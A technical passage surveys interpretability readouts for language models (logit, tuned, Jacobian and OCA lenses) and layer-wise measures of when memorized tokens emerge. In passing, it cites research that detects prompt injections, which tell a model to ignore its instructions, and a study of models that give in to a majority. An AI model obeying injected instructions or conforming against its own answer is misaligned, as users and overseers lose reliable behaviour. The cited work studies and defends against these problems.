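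Part of that six-layer difference may come from where Oskin read each lens rather than from training. Oskin read the logit lens at the last position of the prompt, but read the tuned lens at whichever position was most relevant to the task for each update. The experiment also decoded the separate updates from attention and feed-forward blocks rather than the whole hidden state. "Worst" itself ranked first only in the last three layers. The example therefore shows related material becoming visible earlier in one unusual model trained once, not the model's prediction settling on the memorized word six layers earlier.

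Some feed-forward units remained unreadable even with the tuned lens. The logit lens decoded 38.7% of units to a recognizable category of words. Counting units that either lens could decode raised the share to 65.3%, which left about 35% that neither could decode. In the final layer, only about 10% of units were decodable. The trained map there was close to the identity, so a mismatch of coordinates cannot explain why the rest were unreadable.

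By contrast, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) found in *Surrogate Fidelity* that the choice of lens made little difference when they measured whether different models agree, layer by layer, on yes-or-no questions about a passage. At each layer, they computed the log-odds of "true" against "false" and correlated these values between models. They also removed one sentence at a time from the prompt and correlated the resulting changes. Replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens did not significantly change the results on 100 held-out prompts, though this was an exploratory check with a single random seed and only some of the layers.

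The way they measured agreement helps explain this. Let v be the column for "true" in the unembedding matrix minus the column for "false". Without normalization, the log-odds under the tuned lens are

(Ah + b) · v = (Ah) · v + b · v

The last term is the same for every prompt. Adding a constant or changing the overall scale doesn't change a correlation, so the offset has no effect. The matrix matters only if it changes how the prompts compare with one another along this direction. The models also separated true from false answers almost entirely in the second half of their layers, where a translator usually has less to correct.

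The choice of lens should therefore matter most in the early or middle layers of a model whose coordinates drift a lot, when a result depends on ranks or probabilities across the whole vocabulary. One such result is the earliest layer at which a memorized word ranks first. The choice should matter least near the output, or when a study only compares prompts along one fixed contrast.

However, the choice of lens can matter even when comparing only a few answers. Belrose and colleagues tried to detect prompt injections, messages that tell a model to ignore its instructions, from the probabilities of the possible answers at each layer of Pythia 12B. They scored the detectors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, which Chlenski and colleagues also used, one detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens. On a set of hard science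 questions, it scored 0.81 with the tuned lens and 0.80 with the logit lens, and on another science test the logit lens did better. Unlike a correlation between models, this detector depends on how the answer probabilities for each prompt change across the layers.

A lens that matches the final output better can be worse for choosing where to steer a model. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses readouts to choose the layer where adding a vector to the hidden state will most affect the output. On geography questions, a tuned lens raised the readout score at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B from 0.260 to 0.698. But it picked the best layer for only one of five types of task, whereas the logit lens picked the best layer or came close for four. For analogies, steering at the layer chosen with the tuned lens gave 8% of the full effect available, which the logit lens's choice achieved.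 An added vector passes along the residual stream without going through a translator, so the logit lens, which doesn't use one, predicts the vector's effect better.

The tuned lens's training target can also be unsuitable. *LatentLens* (2026) applies the logit lens and the tuned lens to models that take images as input, at the positions that hold pieces of the image. Compared with the logit lens, the tuned lens made 1.8 percentage points more of these positions interpretable in one combination of language model and image encoder, and fewer in the other three. With OLMo and the image encoder CLIP, it helped in the early layers, but the share of interpretable positions fell by 31 to 44 points in layers 24 to 31. This is probably because the tuned lens learns to show what the model will output next, which at a position inside an image need not be a word for what the image shows.

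## Readouts built from the model's later layers: the Jacobian lens and the ablation lens

A tuned lens learns from examples which final predictions go with which middle states, so its translator may perform computation that the model has not yet done. Two other readouts use the model's own later layers instead. The Jacobian lens measures how small changes to a middle state affect the final states, averaged over many texts. The ablation lens runs the later feed-forward blocks unchanged but replaces the output of the later attention blocks with constants.

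### The average effect of a small change

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the hidden state at position t after layer k. A small change to this state passes through the remaining layers to the final state at the same position and, through attention, to the final states at later positions. A Jacobian is a matrix of such sensitivities. Each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of a final state changes with one coordinate of the middle state. The lens uses an average:

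Jₖ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(k, t) over all prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(hₖ) = Norm(Jₖhₖ) W

If Jₖ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. The average covers 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data, though as few as ten prompts gave good results. For each prompt, fitting takes one backward pass per coordinate of the state, but it needs no labels or training. The matrix is specific to one set of parameters, so *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of models that give in to a majority, refitted the lens for a chat version of Gemma instead of using the base model's lens.

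A Jacobian from a single prompt would mix the model's general tendency to output a word with the concept's particular role in that prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average over many contexts to isolate the general tendency.

This averaging can keep the Jacobian lens from showing a prediction that the model has not yet made. Suppose again that one coordinate of the state at "spilt" records only whether the text contains "crying over spilt", so that its value x is 1 after the phrase and 0 everywhere else. A later feed-forward unit adds max(0, 5x − 4) to the coordinate for "milk", which is 1 after the phrase and 0 elsewhere. A linear map fitted to these examples would learn to add x, and would show "milk" before the unit had run. The slope of the unit's output with respect to x is 5 after the phrase and 0 everywhere else. If the phrase appeared at one position in a thousand, the average slope would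 be 0.005, and the Jacobian lens would show almost nothing. But if the coordinate already stood for "milk" and later layers only moved its value elsewhere, the slope would be 1 in every text and the lens would show the word at full strength.

Real feed-forward units don't switch on and off so cleanly, so the average will include some later recall. But the 1,000 prompts contain only 128,000 tokens, and most idioms will not occur in them. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside researcher to write, makes the same point in general terms. A tiny change is too small to trigger the further processing that a concept normally would, whereas a regression also picks up whatever usually follows from the concept.

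Averaging has a cost, because the result need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, demonstrated this on four open models and worked out what survives. The strength with which the lens passes on a direction is a product:

strength = average size of the effect × consistency over later positions × consistency across contexts

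Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. A document's topic has much the same effect from one position to the next, so the readout preserves it well. By this formula, a direction appears only weakly in the readout if it matters only for the next token or only within one memorized passage.

The Jacobian lens also has no offset. If the later layers add the same vector to every state, that vector does not depend on the middle state and so does not affect the Jacobian. The lens therefore corrects for a change of coordinates but, like the logit lens, omits any constant vector the later layers add.

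### Words the model may say now or later

A 128-token prompt has 8,256 pairs that match a position with itself or a later one. Only 128 of them, about 1.6%, match a position with itself and so concern the next token. The lens therefore shows which words a state makes the model more likely to output now or later. The next token gets more than 1.6% of the weight, because a state tends to strongly affect the output at its own position. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) found the strength of the Jacobians concentrated in these same-position pairs and at a few particular positions in the text.

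In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At "ook", in the middle of "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first across a range of layers. The token that the model was about to write, "edly", ranked first only in the final layers. Reciting a memorized passage is a lot like copying one, so there too the right token might not reach the top of the readout until nearly the last layer, even if the final output gives it a probability close to 1.

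The researchers number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts were noisy for roughly the first third of the network. From about layer 38 to layer 92 they usually contained recognizable concepts, and they shifted to the next token only in the last few layers. The lens's top tokens almost never included the model's actual next token in the early layers. They included it slowly more often from the end of the noisy stretch, then much more often just before the output.

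Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers lack words that the model could output or whether the lens fails to decode them. An experiment that does not depend on the lens suggests that something does change at about layer 38. They replaced a country's name in the input with a blend of the vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the state shifted smoothly with the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 it was close to one country or the other. Earlier layers may still hold readable words, since Lee and colleagues used the lens to decode "dog" well within the first third of GLM-5.2. However, "dog" only had to outrank "grass" in that test, which is much easier than outranking the whole vocabulary.

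### The comparison with the logit and tuned lenses

*J-Space* (2026), an article that explains the method, gives a small example with Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers. After "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the logit lens showed "spider" and "legs" only after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24. "Spiders" would be an odd next word here, but the model must identify the animal to predict how many legs it has.

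Gurnee and colleagues ran a systematic version of this test on Sonnet 4.5. They wrote six sets of prompts in which each prompt required a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the output. They counted how often each lens placed the concept among its top tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, narrowly ahead of the logit lens on two and well ahead on four. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing on two sets, where the next token was an uninformative full stop or line break. In one prompt, the model had to identify the planet Mars to reach the answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments below layer 58. The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward.

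The Jacobian lens's directions also had a larger effect on the model's output. On the multi-step questions, removing its direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's. Using its directions to swap one concept for another also switched the answer more often, in Claude models of three sizes.

The order reversed when the researchers measured how closely each lens matched the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst, behind even the logit lens through most of the network. In the noisy early layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its offset, which is the same for every input. Gurnee and colleagues count the Jacobian lens's poor match in its favour, since they did not design it to anticipate the output. But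 the poor match is a limitation for studying memorized text, where the memorized word is the model's output.

These tests counted a concept as recovered if it appeared at any layer, so they provide little evidence about whether a lens finds it at the right depth. Better evidence comes from the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Claude Opus 4.5, where the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers. The researchers then altered each number inside the model, using differences between average states instead of the lens. Altering 21 changed the answer only around layer 71, altering 42 only around layer 79, and altering 49 only in the last few layers. These matched the layers where the lens had shown each number. However, this is one calculation in one model, and its steps have to happen in order. A phrase that a model recalls all at once may not produce such a clear sequence.

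### Replications, and the failure on GPT-2

The outside reviewer replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B but attributed most of the lens's advantage over the logit lens to its counting of later tokens. In the paper's tests, versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. The review gives the example of a model that retrieves "basketball" when it processes "Michael Jordan", before any question about sport. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to come later, so counting later tokens helps find it. The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and sees it mainly as a way to generate hypotheses.

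*JLence*, an open replication, rebuilt the Jacobian lens from a written description and ran it on four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located, the Jacobian lens placed "Paris" in the top five between layers 7 and 13 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The logit lens ranked it between 173rd and 7,962nd in the middle layers and began to detect it only at about layer 22. In Gemma-2-9b, the Jacobian lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25 and the logit lens by layer 31.

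An early "Paris" on this prompt is ambiguous, though, because the model may have worked out the capital of France or may have linked the Eiffel Tower with the city where it stands. A prompt about a landmark outside the capital would distinguish these explanations.

*JLence* also measured how often each lens's top token matched the model's. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens matched as often as the Jacobian lens or more often. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the Jacobian lens did better, matching 10.7% of the time at layer 19 compared with 2.7% for the logit lens. One of Anthropic's main findings was that removing the lens's strongest directions at each position damaged Claude's multi-step reasoning far more than its ordinary text prediction. This finding did not carry over to any of the four models. In Gemma-2-9b, removing a fixed set of 40 such directions lowered multi-step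 reasoning by 35.6%, but removing random directions lowered it by 31.8%.

The Jacobian lens did clearly worse than the logit lens in the GPT-2 replication, mentioned earlier as a sign of how well that model suits the logit lens. It won at none of 11 layers in the smallest model and at one of 23 in the next size up, by a single rank. Model size, the implementation and the measure of success could each explain this.

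A coding error is unlikely, because the code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the identity matrix replaced Jₖ, and its derivatives agreed almost perfectly with the effects of changing the states. Leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the average when fitting the lens improved the typical rank of the right token in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still did far better. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found no meaningful gain from leaving out the first few positions, so GPT-2's early positions seem to distort the average in a way that Claude's do not.

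The choice of measure explains more of the difference between the GPT-2 and Claude results. The main GPT-2 test measured the rank of the model's own next token, and the Jacobian lens also did badly on that measure in Claude. *JLence* shows how much the measure matters within a single model. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the Jacobian lens did no better than the logit lens at matching the next token, but it found "Paris" many layers earlier. The GPT-2 experiment did not test for unspoken intermediate concepts, where the Jacobian lens does best.

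It did include a test that should have suited the Jacobian lens, predicting the tokens one to five places further on, but the lens did worse there too. At the layer tested in the smallest model, it typically gave those tokens 3,000 to 8,000 times less probability than the logit lens did. Many of them will have been common words and punctuation, which a lens can predict well without decoding anything specific to the text, but that does not obviously explain so large a gap.

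Model size may be part of the explanation, but these experiments cannot isolate its effect. Next-token agreement improves with size among the Qwen models, but these models are also much newer than GPT-2 and differ from it in design and training. Gurnee and colleagues studied mainly large production models and say they do not know how their findings change with scale. The GPT-2 result is therefore good evidence against using the Jacobian lens to find the layer at which GPT-2 forms a next-token prediction, but only weak evidence about using the lens to study intermediate concepts in large models.

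### Running the later feed-forward blocks

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced the Optimal Constant Attention (OCA) lens, which keeps part of the later computation instead of approximating all of it. To decode the last position's state after layer k, the lens runs the remaining layers at that position but replaces each attention output with a constant vector a. The attention step in each of these layers becomes m = h + a, where h is the state entering the layer, and everything else runs as usual. Each layer has its own constant, which is the same for every prompt, so no information from earlier positions can reach the last one after layer k. If the prompt is "crying over spilt" and the readout after layer 10 gives "milk", the state at "spilt" already contained whatever information from "crying over" the later feed-forward blocks needed to produce it.

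Training chooses the constants that bring the readout closest to the model's own output. Li and Janson argue that zeros or averages would be worse, because a badly chosen replacement not only deletes information but can also make the later blocks respond as if the input were a different text, or give them a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

The constants give training little room to learn anything else. Halfway through the largest GPT-2, the OCA lens has 24 constants of 1,600 numbers each, 38,400 in total, compared with more than 2.5 million for the tuned lens's translator at the same layer. Because the constants are the same for every prompt, they cannot encode that a certain phrase leads to "milk", so any recall in this readout comes from the model's own feed-forward blocks.

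On the largest GPT-2, the OCA lens had a much lower loss (distance from the model's own output) than the tuned lens. Its loss fell below 0.01 at around layer 35 of 48, while the tuned lens's loss never got that low, even at the last layer. So after layer 35, the last position needs hardly any more information from the rest of the text. This fits a separate test in the same paper, where attention layers 30 to 34 contributed most to bringing a fact's answer to the last position.

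A lens could reach a lower loss by using the state differently from the model. To check this, Li and Janson altered the states and applied two measures of causal faithfulness that Belrose and colleagues had proposed. The first is the correlation between how much each change moves the readout and how much it moves the model's output. The second is how similar the directions of those two movements are. Both measures run from −1 to 1, and the OCA lens scored significantly higher than the tuned lens on both at every layer. The main test changed the states along directions that mattered to the lens being tested, so the changes were not identical for the two lenses, but other kinds of change gave similar results.

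The OCA lens was also better than the tuned lens at finding correct answers when the model's final output is wrong. Li and Janson tested both lenses on 15 text-classification tasks. For each lens, they took the best accuracy at any layer and subtracted the accuracy of the model's output. When the prompt contained wrongly labelled examples, this gain was larger with the OCA lens on 11 of the 15 tasks. On a task that sorts Wikipedia articles by topic, the gain was 28.8 percentage points with the OCA lens and 19.2 with the tuned lens.

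### The four readouts on one memorized word

Suppose that by layer 10 of a 24-layer model, attention has moved the information from "crying over" to the position of "spilt". A feed-forward block at layer 16 then retrieves "milk" and adds it to the state, where it stays until the output.

| Readout | Where "milk" could first rank high | What the readout would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | After layer 16, or later if the word starts out in other coordinates | Whether the word was there earlier in another form |
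| Tuned lens | From layer 10, if the translator has learned what the phrase leads to | Whether the model or the translator did the recalling |
| Jacobian lens | After layer 16, perhaps below related words | Whether the model will say the word next or only later |
| OCA lens | From layer 10 | Which later feed-forward block recalls the word |

In this case the OCA and Jacobian lenses together would place the recall between layers 10 and 16. The upper limit is less certain than the lower one, because a late appearance under the Jacobian lens could also mean that the averaging had weakened a signal specific to the phrase. Gurnee and colleagues found that most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed little when they removed the lens's strongest directions, so a model may be able to recite a passage without the kind of content this lens detects.

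If the next word of a memorized passage depended on a name twenty tokens back, and attention retrieved that name only at layer 20, the OCA lens could not reliably show the word before layer 20, however well the model had memorized the passage. This differs from the "milk" example, where the prediction requires nothing more from the text after layer 10.

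## What it means for a token to appear at a layer

A claim such as "milk appears at layer 16" depends on the readout and on what counts as appearing. A token can enter the top ten, reach first place, stay there, or pass a certain probability, and these can happen many layers apart. Researchers use all of these criteria, so two studies of the same model can report different layers without contradicting each other.

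The numbers below are invented to illustrate the difference. They describe the prediction trajectory, the sequence of distributions read from successive layers, for "milk" after "crying over spilt" in an eight-layer model.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of "milk" | 3,000 | 400 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

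Four common measures give four different layers:

| Measure | Layer | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| First time in the top ten | 3 | When does "milk" become one of a few candidates? |
| First time at rank 1 | 4 | When does "milk" first beat every other token? |
| Prediction depth | 6 | From which layer on does the top token stay the same? |
| Probability above one half | 7 | When does "milk" outweigh all other tokens combined? |

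Three of these are onset layers, meaning the first layer at which a token passes some threshold of rank or probability. Prediction depth differs because it also depends on every later layer.

At layer 5, "milk" drops to second place although its probability rises from 0.12 to 0.20, because another token has risen further. A token with a probability above one half always ranks first, but many correct predictions never get that high, so a study that uses this threshold covers only predictions the model is confident about. Rank is closer to the 32-token test for memorization, which doesn't use probability. But a token's probability can keep rising after it reaches first place, and Haviv and colleagues need both measures to describe idiom recall in two phases. Chen and colleagues avoid thresholds in their twenty-model comparison by plotting the average probability at each layer for memorized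 and unmemorized text.

### Reaching first place and keeping it

Tokens that reach first place often lose it at a later layer. *Darkness Visible* records the layer at which the correct next token first reaches the top rank under the tuned lens in GPT-2 Small. Adding up these figures shows that after ten of the twelve layers, 40.2% of correct tokens had ranked first at some point. At that layer, 34.9% ranked first, so about one in eight of the tokens that had ranked first had been overtaken.

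*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* mostly uses the layer where a token first crosses a rank threshold to measure the least computation needed to produce it. This works only if the first appearance isn't luck, and an early readout that favours frequent tokens will sometimes be right just because the next word is common. The paper also reports the last crossing, after which the token stays within the threshold, and finds similar overall patterns.

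Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) introduced prediction depth for image classifiers in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. At each layer, they gave an image the most common label among the 30 training images with the most similar internal states. The image's prediction depth was the earliest layer at which this label matched the network's final answer and continued to match it at every later layer. Belrose and colleagues adapted the idea to language models by replacing the neighbours' label with a lens's top token.

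The same word can settle as the model's top prediction at different layers in different contexts. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the largest GPT-2, where the top prediction was "artist" at two positions in the same text. It settled at layer 25 of 48 at one position and at layer 40 at the other.

They also found that the top tokens tend to settle in order of rank, highest first. An untrained copy of the network with random weights showed the same tendency, though more weakly. This is probably because the highest scores in a large vocabulary lie further apart than the scores below them, so late updates reorder the lower ranks more easily. A top token settling before the others is therefore not evidence of recall, since this also tends to happen in an untrained network.

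In recent models, most tokens settle late. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, used the logit lens to measure prediction depth in six open models as they generated text. The share of tokens that settled in the last quarter of the layers ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B, and it was above half in five of the six models. In gpt-oss-20B, the median token settled at the 21st of 24 layers. Some of this lateness may come from the logit lens itself. Still, a memorized word that settles at 85% of a model's depth may settle no later than an ordinary one, so late settling is evidence about memorization only when compared with other text from the same model.

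### Entropy and distance from the final output

The measures so far follow one token. Entropy describes how widely a readout spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Eight equally likely tokens give an entropy of 3 bits, and complete certainty gives zero. Calculating entropy doesn't require knowing the right continuation, but entropy doesn't show which token is favoured. A readout that gives "wine" a probability of 0.99 has very low entropy even when the right continuation is "milk".

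Ali, Caso and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Lens*, calculated the entropy of the logit lens at every layer. They defined the candidates as the smallest set of tokens that together hold 60% of the probability. In four models, layer-to-layer changes in entropy had rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 with changes in the number of candidates. So when entropy rises or falls between layers, the number of candidates usually does too.

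Across the layers, entropy starts high and gradually falls in GPT models, but in Llama models it starts low, rises to a long plateau and falls near the end. The low start is probably due to the false confidence that the final normalization can give early states, so low entropy in an early layer is poor evidence of recall.

Hu also found that entropy rose, then fell in the middle of the network, before the top token settled. The readout first narrows to a few candidates and later settles on one. This matches the invented trajectory, where "milk" is among the top ten at layer 3 but competes with another token until layer 6.

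Ali and colleagues suggest that the entropy curve also shows how memorization is distributed over the layers. They start from the surprise of a text, −log₂ p, which is low if the model has memorized the text. They then replace this surprise with the average surprise under the model's own probabilities, which is the entropy. The two agree if the readout's probabilities match how often each token comes next, but early readouts are often far from that. For a known passage, the surprise of the correct token can be calculated directly, without the substitution. In the invented trajectory, the surprise of "milk" falls from 13.3 bits at layer 1 to 3.1 at layer 4 and 0.3 at layer 8.

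Another approach is to measure how far each readout is from the final distribution. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares two distributions p and q with their average m:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Unlike the KL divergence, it is symmetric, and in bits it always lies between 0 and 1. They count a token as settled once the smallest distance so far is 0.5 or less. They describe this as a strict notion of settling, but the smallest distance so far can never rise, so the measure gives the first layer where the readout comes close to the final distribution, not the layer after which it stays close. If a readout comes close at layer 10, moves away and returns at layer 30, the token counts as settled at layer 10.

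It also depends heavily on the threshold. If all tokens other than "milk" are grouped together, the invented trajectory has these distances from its final layer:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Chen, Peng and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. With these, the token would settle at layers 1, 4 and 6 respectively. In their own experiment, reasoning models tended to be more accurate on answers with a larger share of late-settling tokens. The relationship was clear with a threshold of 0.5 but much flatter with 0.25.

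### What an average can hide

Studies usually report an average rank over many prompts, which can be far from the rank on any one of them. Suppose "milk" and 99 similar targets are read at the same layer, where 90 of them rank first and ten rank 3,000th. The average rank is about 301, which suggests that the model is still far from the answers, although most of them already rank first. The average would be the same if every target ranked about 301st. The median, which is 1 in the first case and about 301 in the second, distinguishes the two, as does the share of targets at rank 1.

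Averaging onset layers has the same problem. In *Darkness Visible*, 9.7% of correct tokens first became the top prediction either before any layer had run or after the first one. Only 5.3% did so over the next four layers, and 25.2% over the five after that. The average onset for all these tokens is 5.8 layers, just after the stretch where the fewest arrived, so it is typical of neither the early group nor the late one.

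Word type explains part of such splits. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that in Pythia 6.9B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. A memorized passage with equal numbers of each would have an average onset between layers 12 and 13. A passage with more function words would seem to emerge earlier than one with fewer, even if the model recalled both equally well. Comparisons between memorized and other text therefore need to match the types of words or report the whole distribution of onset layers.

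### Prediction depth and the time of learning

Belrose and colleagues tested whether prediction depth reflects something about the model beyond the lens. They used a version of Pythia 12B trained on text with duplicates removed, along with 143 checkpoints (copies of the model saved at equal intervals during training). For each question in a set of multiple-choice tasks, they found the training step after which the model's answer no longer changed. They correlated that step with the question's prediction depth in the finished model.

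The correlation was positive on all 11 reported tasks when depth was measured with the tuned lens, and higher than with the logit lens on eight of them. The table shows six of the 11 tasks.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA (everyday physics) | 0.66 | 0.62 | 76.1% |
| LogiQA (logic puzzles) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 21.4% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.41 | −0.10 | 53.0% |
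| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.52 | 0.54 | 63.9% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.40 | 0.44 | 40.4% |
| RTE (a similar task) | 0.16 | 0.35 | 60.0% |

The logit lens did better on the tasks in the last three rows. The two lenses differed most on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing. The correlation there was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens, so using only the logit lens would have led to the opposite conclusion about that task.

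Answers that settle late in training thus tend to settle late in the network. Baldock and colleagues had found the same in image classifiers. In one experiment, they gave 40% of the training images random labels, which a network can only memorize. The network first assigned these images to their true classes and learned the false labels later in training. The trained network's layers showed the same sequence, with the true class in earlier layers and the false label in later ones. If language models behave this way, a memorized continuation that contradicts a general pattern should appear in later layers.

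However, the nearest-neighbour method favours that result. An image of a bird labelled "truck" has birds as its neighbours until some layer moves it close to images of trucks, even if an earlier layer already marks it as an exception. Baldock and colleagues expected their findings to hold beyond image classification but did not test this.

The multiple-choice results are weaker evidence about memorized text than they seem, because they measure when an answer stopped changing, whether or not it was right. On LogiQA, the model did worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, yet the correlation was 0.50. A fixed preference for one answer could produce such a correlation by itself. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that on a sentiment task, Pythia 6.9B favoured "positive" on average until the last layer. If a model has the same preference from early in training, the questions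 it finally answers "positive" will settle early both in training and in the layers, however easy or hard they are.

Choosing from a short list also differs from recall. In the same study, models brought the permitted answers to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the network and chose between them in the second half. The researchers confirmed this by copying hidden states from the sentiment task into runs on MMLU, a test whose answers are A, B, C or D. The model still answered with one of the four letters after a copy in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a copy in a later one. Prediction depth on such a task mostly measures where the model chooses between the options. The model has no such list when it completes "crying over spilt" and has to find "milk" among tens of thousands of tokens.

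Models can also memorize text early in training. Eichin and colleagues found that Pythia learned some text word for word while it was learning basic grammar, or even before, and almost half of their memorized passages already passed the 32-token test at an early point in training. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, found that a passage's place in the training order did not affect its chance of being memorized. If a passage occurs only once, when the model learns it may therefore depend mostly on when it appears in training, which has no obvious connection with how many layers the model needs to recall it.

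The model is a further limitation because it was trained on text with duplicates removed, which tends to reduce memorization. A more direct test would be to take passages that Pythia is known to reproduce and find, for each token, the checkpoint after which it remains the model's top prediction. Correlating that training step with the token's prediction depth, separately for common and rare words, would show whether tokens learned later in training also settle at later layers in memorized text.

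## Bias towards frequent tokens and against rare memorized ones

The layer at which a memorized word appears depends partly on how much probability the readout gives that word in general. If a readout gives "milk" too little probability in every context, "milk" will become the top prediction after "crying over spilt" only in a late layer, even if the model retrieved it in an earlier one. Averaging a readout's probabilities over many texts shows which tokens it favours.

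### Marginal bias

Belrose and colleagues compare two averages for each token v in the vocabulary: p̄(v), the probability the final layer gives it on average over a large body of text, and q̄ₖ(v), the average under the readout at layer k. The readout is unbiased if the two are equal for every token. The marginal bias is the KL divergence between them:

marginal bias at layer k = Σ p̄(v) log₂(p̄(v) / q̄ₖ(v))

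In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a marginal bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Each bit is a factor of two, so the lens's average probability is typically 16 to 32 times too low for the tokens the model predicts. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, a factor of about 1.005. The tuned lens was much less biased.

GPT-Neo may be an extreme case. The logit lens was this biased even though Belrose and colleagues kept the model's last layer in both lenses, as in the extended logit lens. GPT-Neo-2.7B also uses one matrix for both input and output. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* compares it with Pythia 2.8B, which has separate matrices and the same number of layers. Even with a tuned lens, GPT-Neo's early readouts were as much as 15 bits further from its final output than Pythia's were from its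 own, and the two models' curves began to converge only around layer 10. The models differ in other ways too, but a bias of 4 to 5 bits can't be assumed for the logit lens in general.

The comparison between the two Pythia models also shows that marginal bias is a poor measure of prediction quality. The larger model predicts text much better, but the two models' average token probabilities are nearly the same because both have learned how often each token occurs. A readout that ignored the prompt and always gave each token its average probability would have no marginal bias.

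### Why a biased trajectory is not a belief being updated

Belrose and colleagues argue that a biased prediction trajectory cannot be read as a belief that changes as each layer adds evidence. A rational believer's current probability must equal the average of the later probabilities, given everything known now, so someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow, whatever the evidence turns out to be, should already be more confident today.

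If the logit lens and the final layer give a token different average probabilities, a bettor can profit from the difference without reading the text. Suppose the lens gives "the" an average probability of 0.002 at some layer, while the final layer gives it 0.05. At each position, the bettor buys a ticket that pays 1 if a token drawn from the final distribution is "the". The ticket's price is the probability the lens gives "the" at that position. The ticket costs 0.002 and pays 0.05 on average, so the bettor makes an average profit of 0.048 per token, and a rational believer would not keep selling tickets at that price.

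Removing the marginal bias prevents this bet but not every bet. Suppose a readout gives a token probability 0.1 in half of all contexts, where the final layer gives it 0.5, and 0.5 in the other half, where the final layer gives it 0.1. Both average 0.3, so the marginal bias for this token is zero, but the bettor can still profit by buying only when the price is 0.1. The tuned lens's low marginal bias therefore removes one objection to interpreting its trajectory as a changing belief, but doesn't show that this interpretation is correct.

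### Word frequency in the output step

The logit lens does not favour common tokens in every model. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that in the early layers of Pythia 6.9B, the lens gave common tokens far too little probability, and most of its top tokens came from outside the thousand most common. There are tens of thousands of these less common tokens, so almost random scores would usually rank one of them first.

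In the smallest GPT-2, part of the output step pushes the other way. The final normalization ends by adding a learned offset b, so the scores are a sum of two parts:

scores = (g × (h − mean(h)) / s(h)) W + bW

The second part, bW, is the same for every prompt and every layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that it raises the probability of common words. When they removed b from the smallest GPT-2, the divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies in its training text rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In the two largest GPT-2 models, it rose only from 0.14 to 0.17.

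The logit lens adds this same offset to every state it decodes, so in a small model its output can be biased towards common words even when the state is not. Kobayashi and colleagues found such a case in BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Just before BERT added the offset, its states were almost perpendicular to the offset, so they contained very little of the frequency information that the offset supplied.

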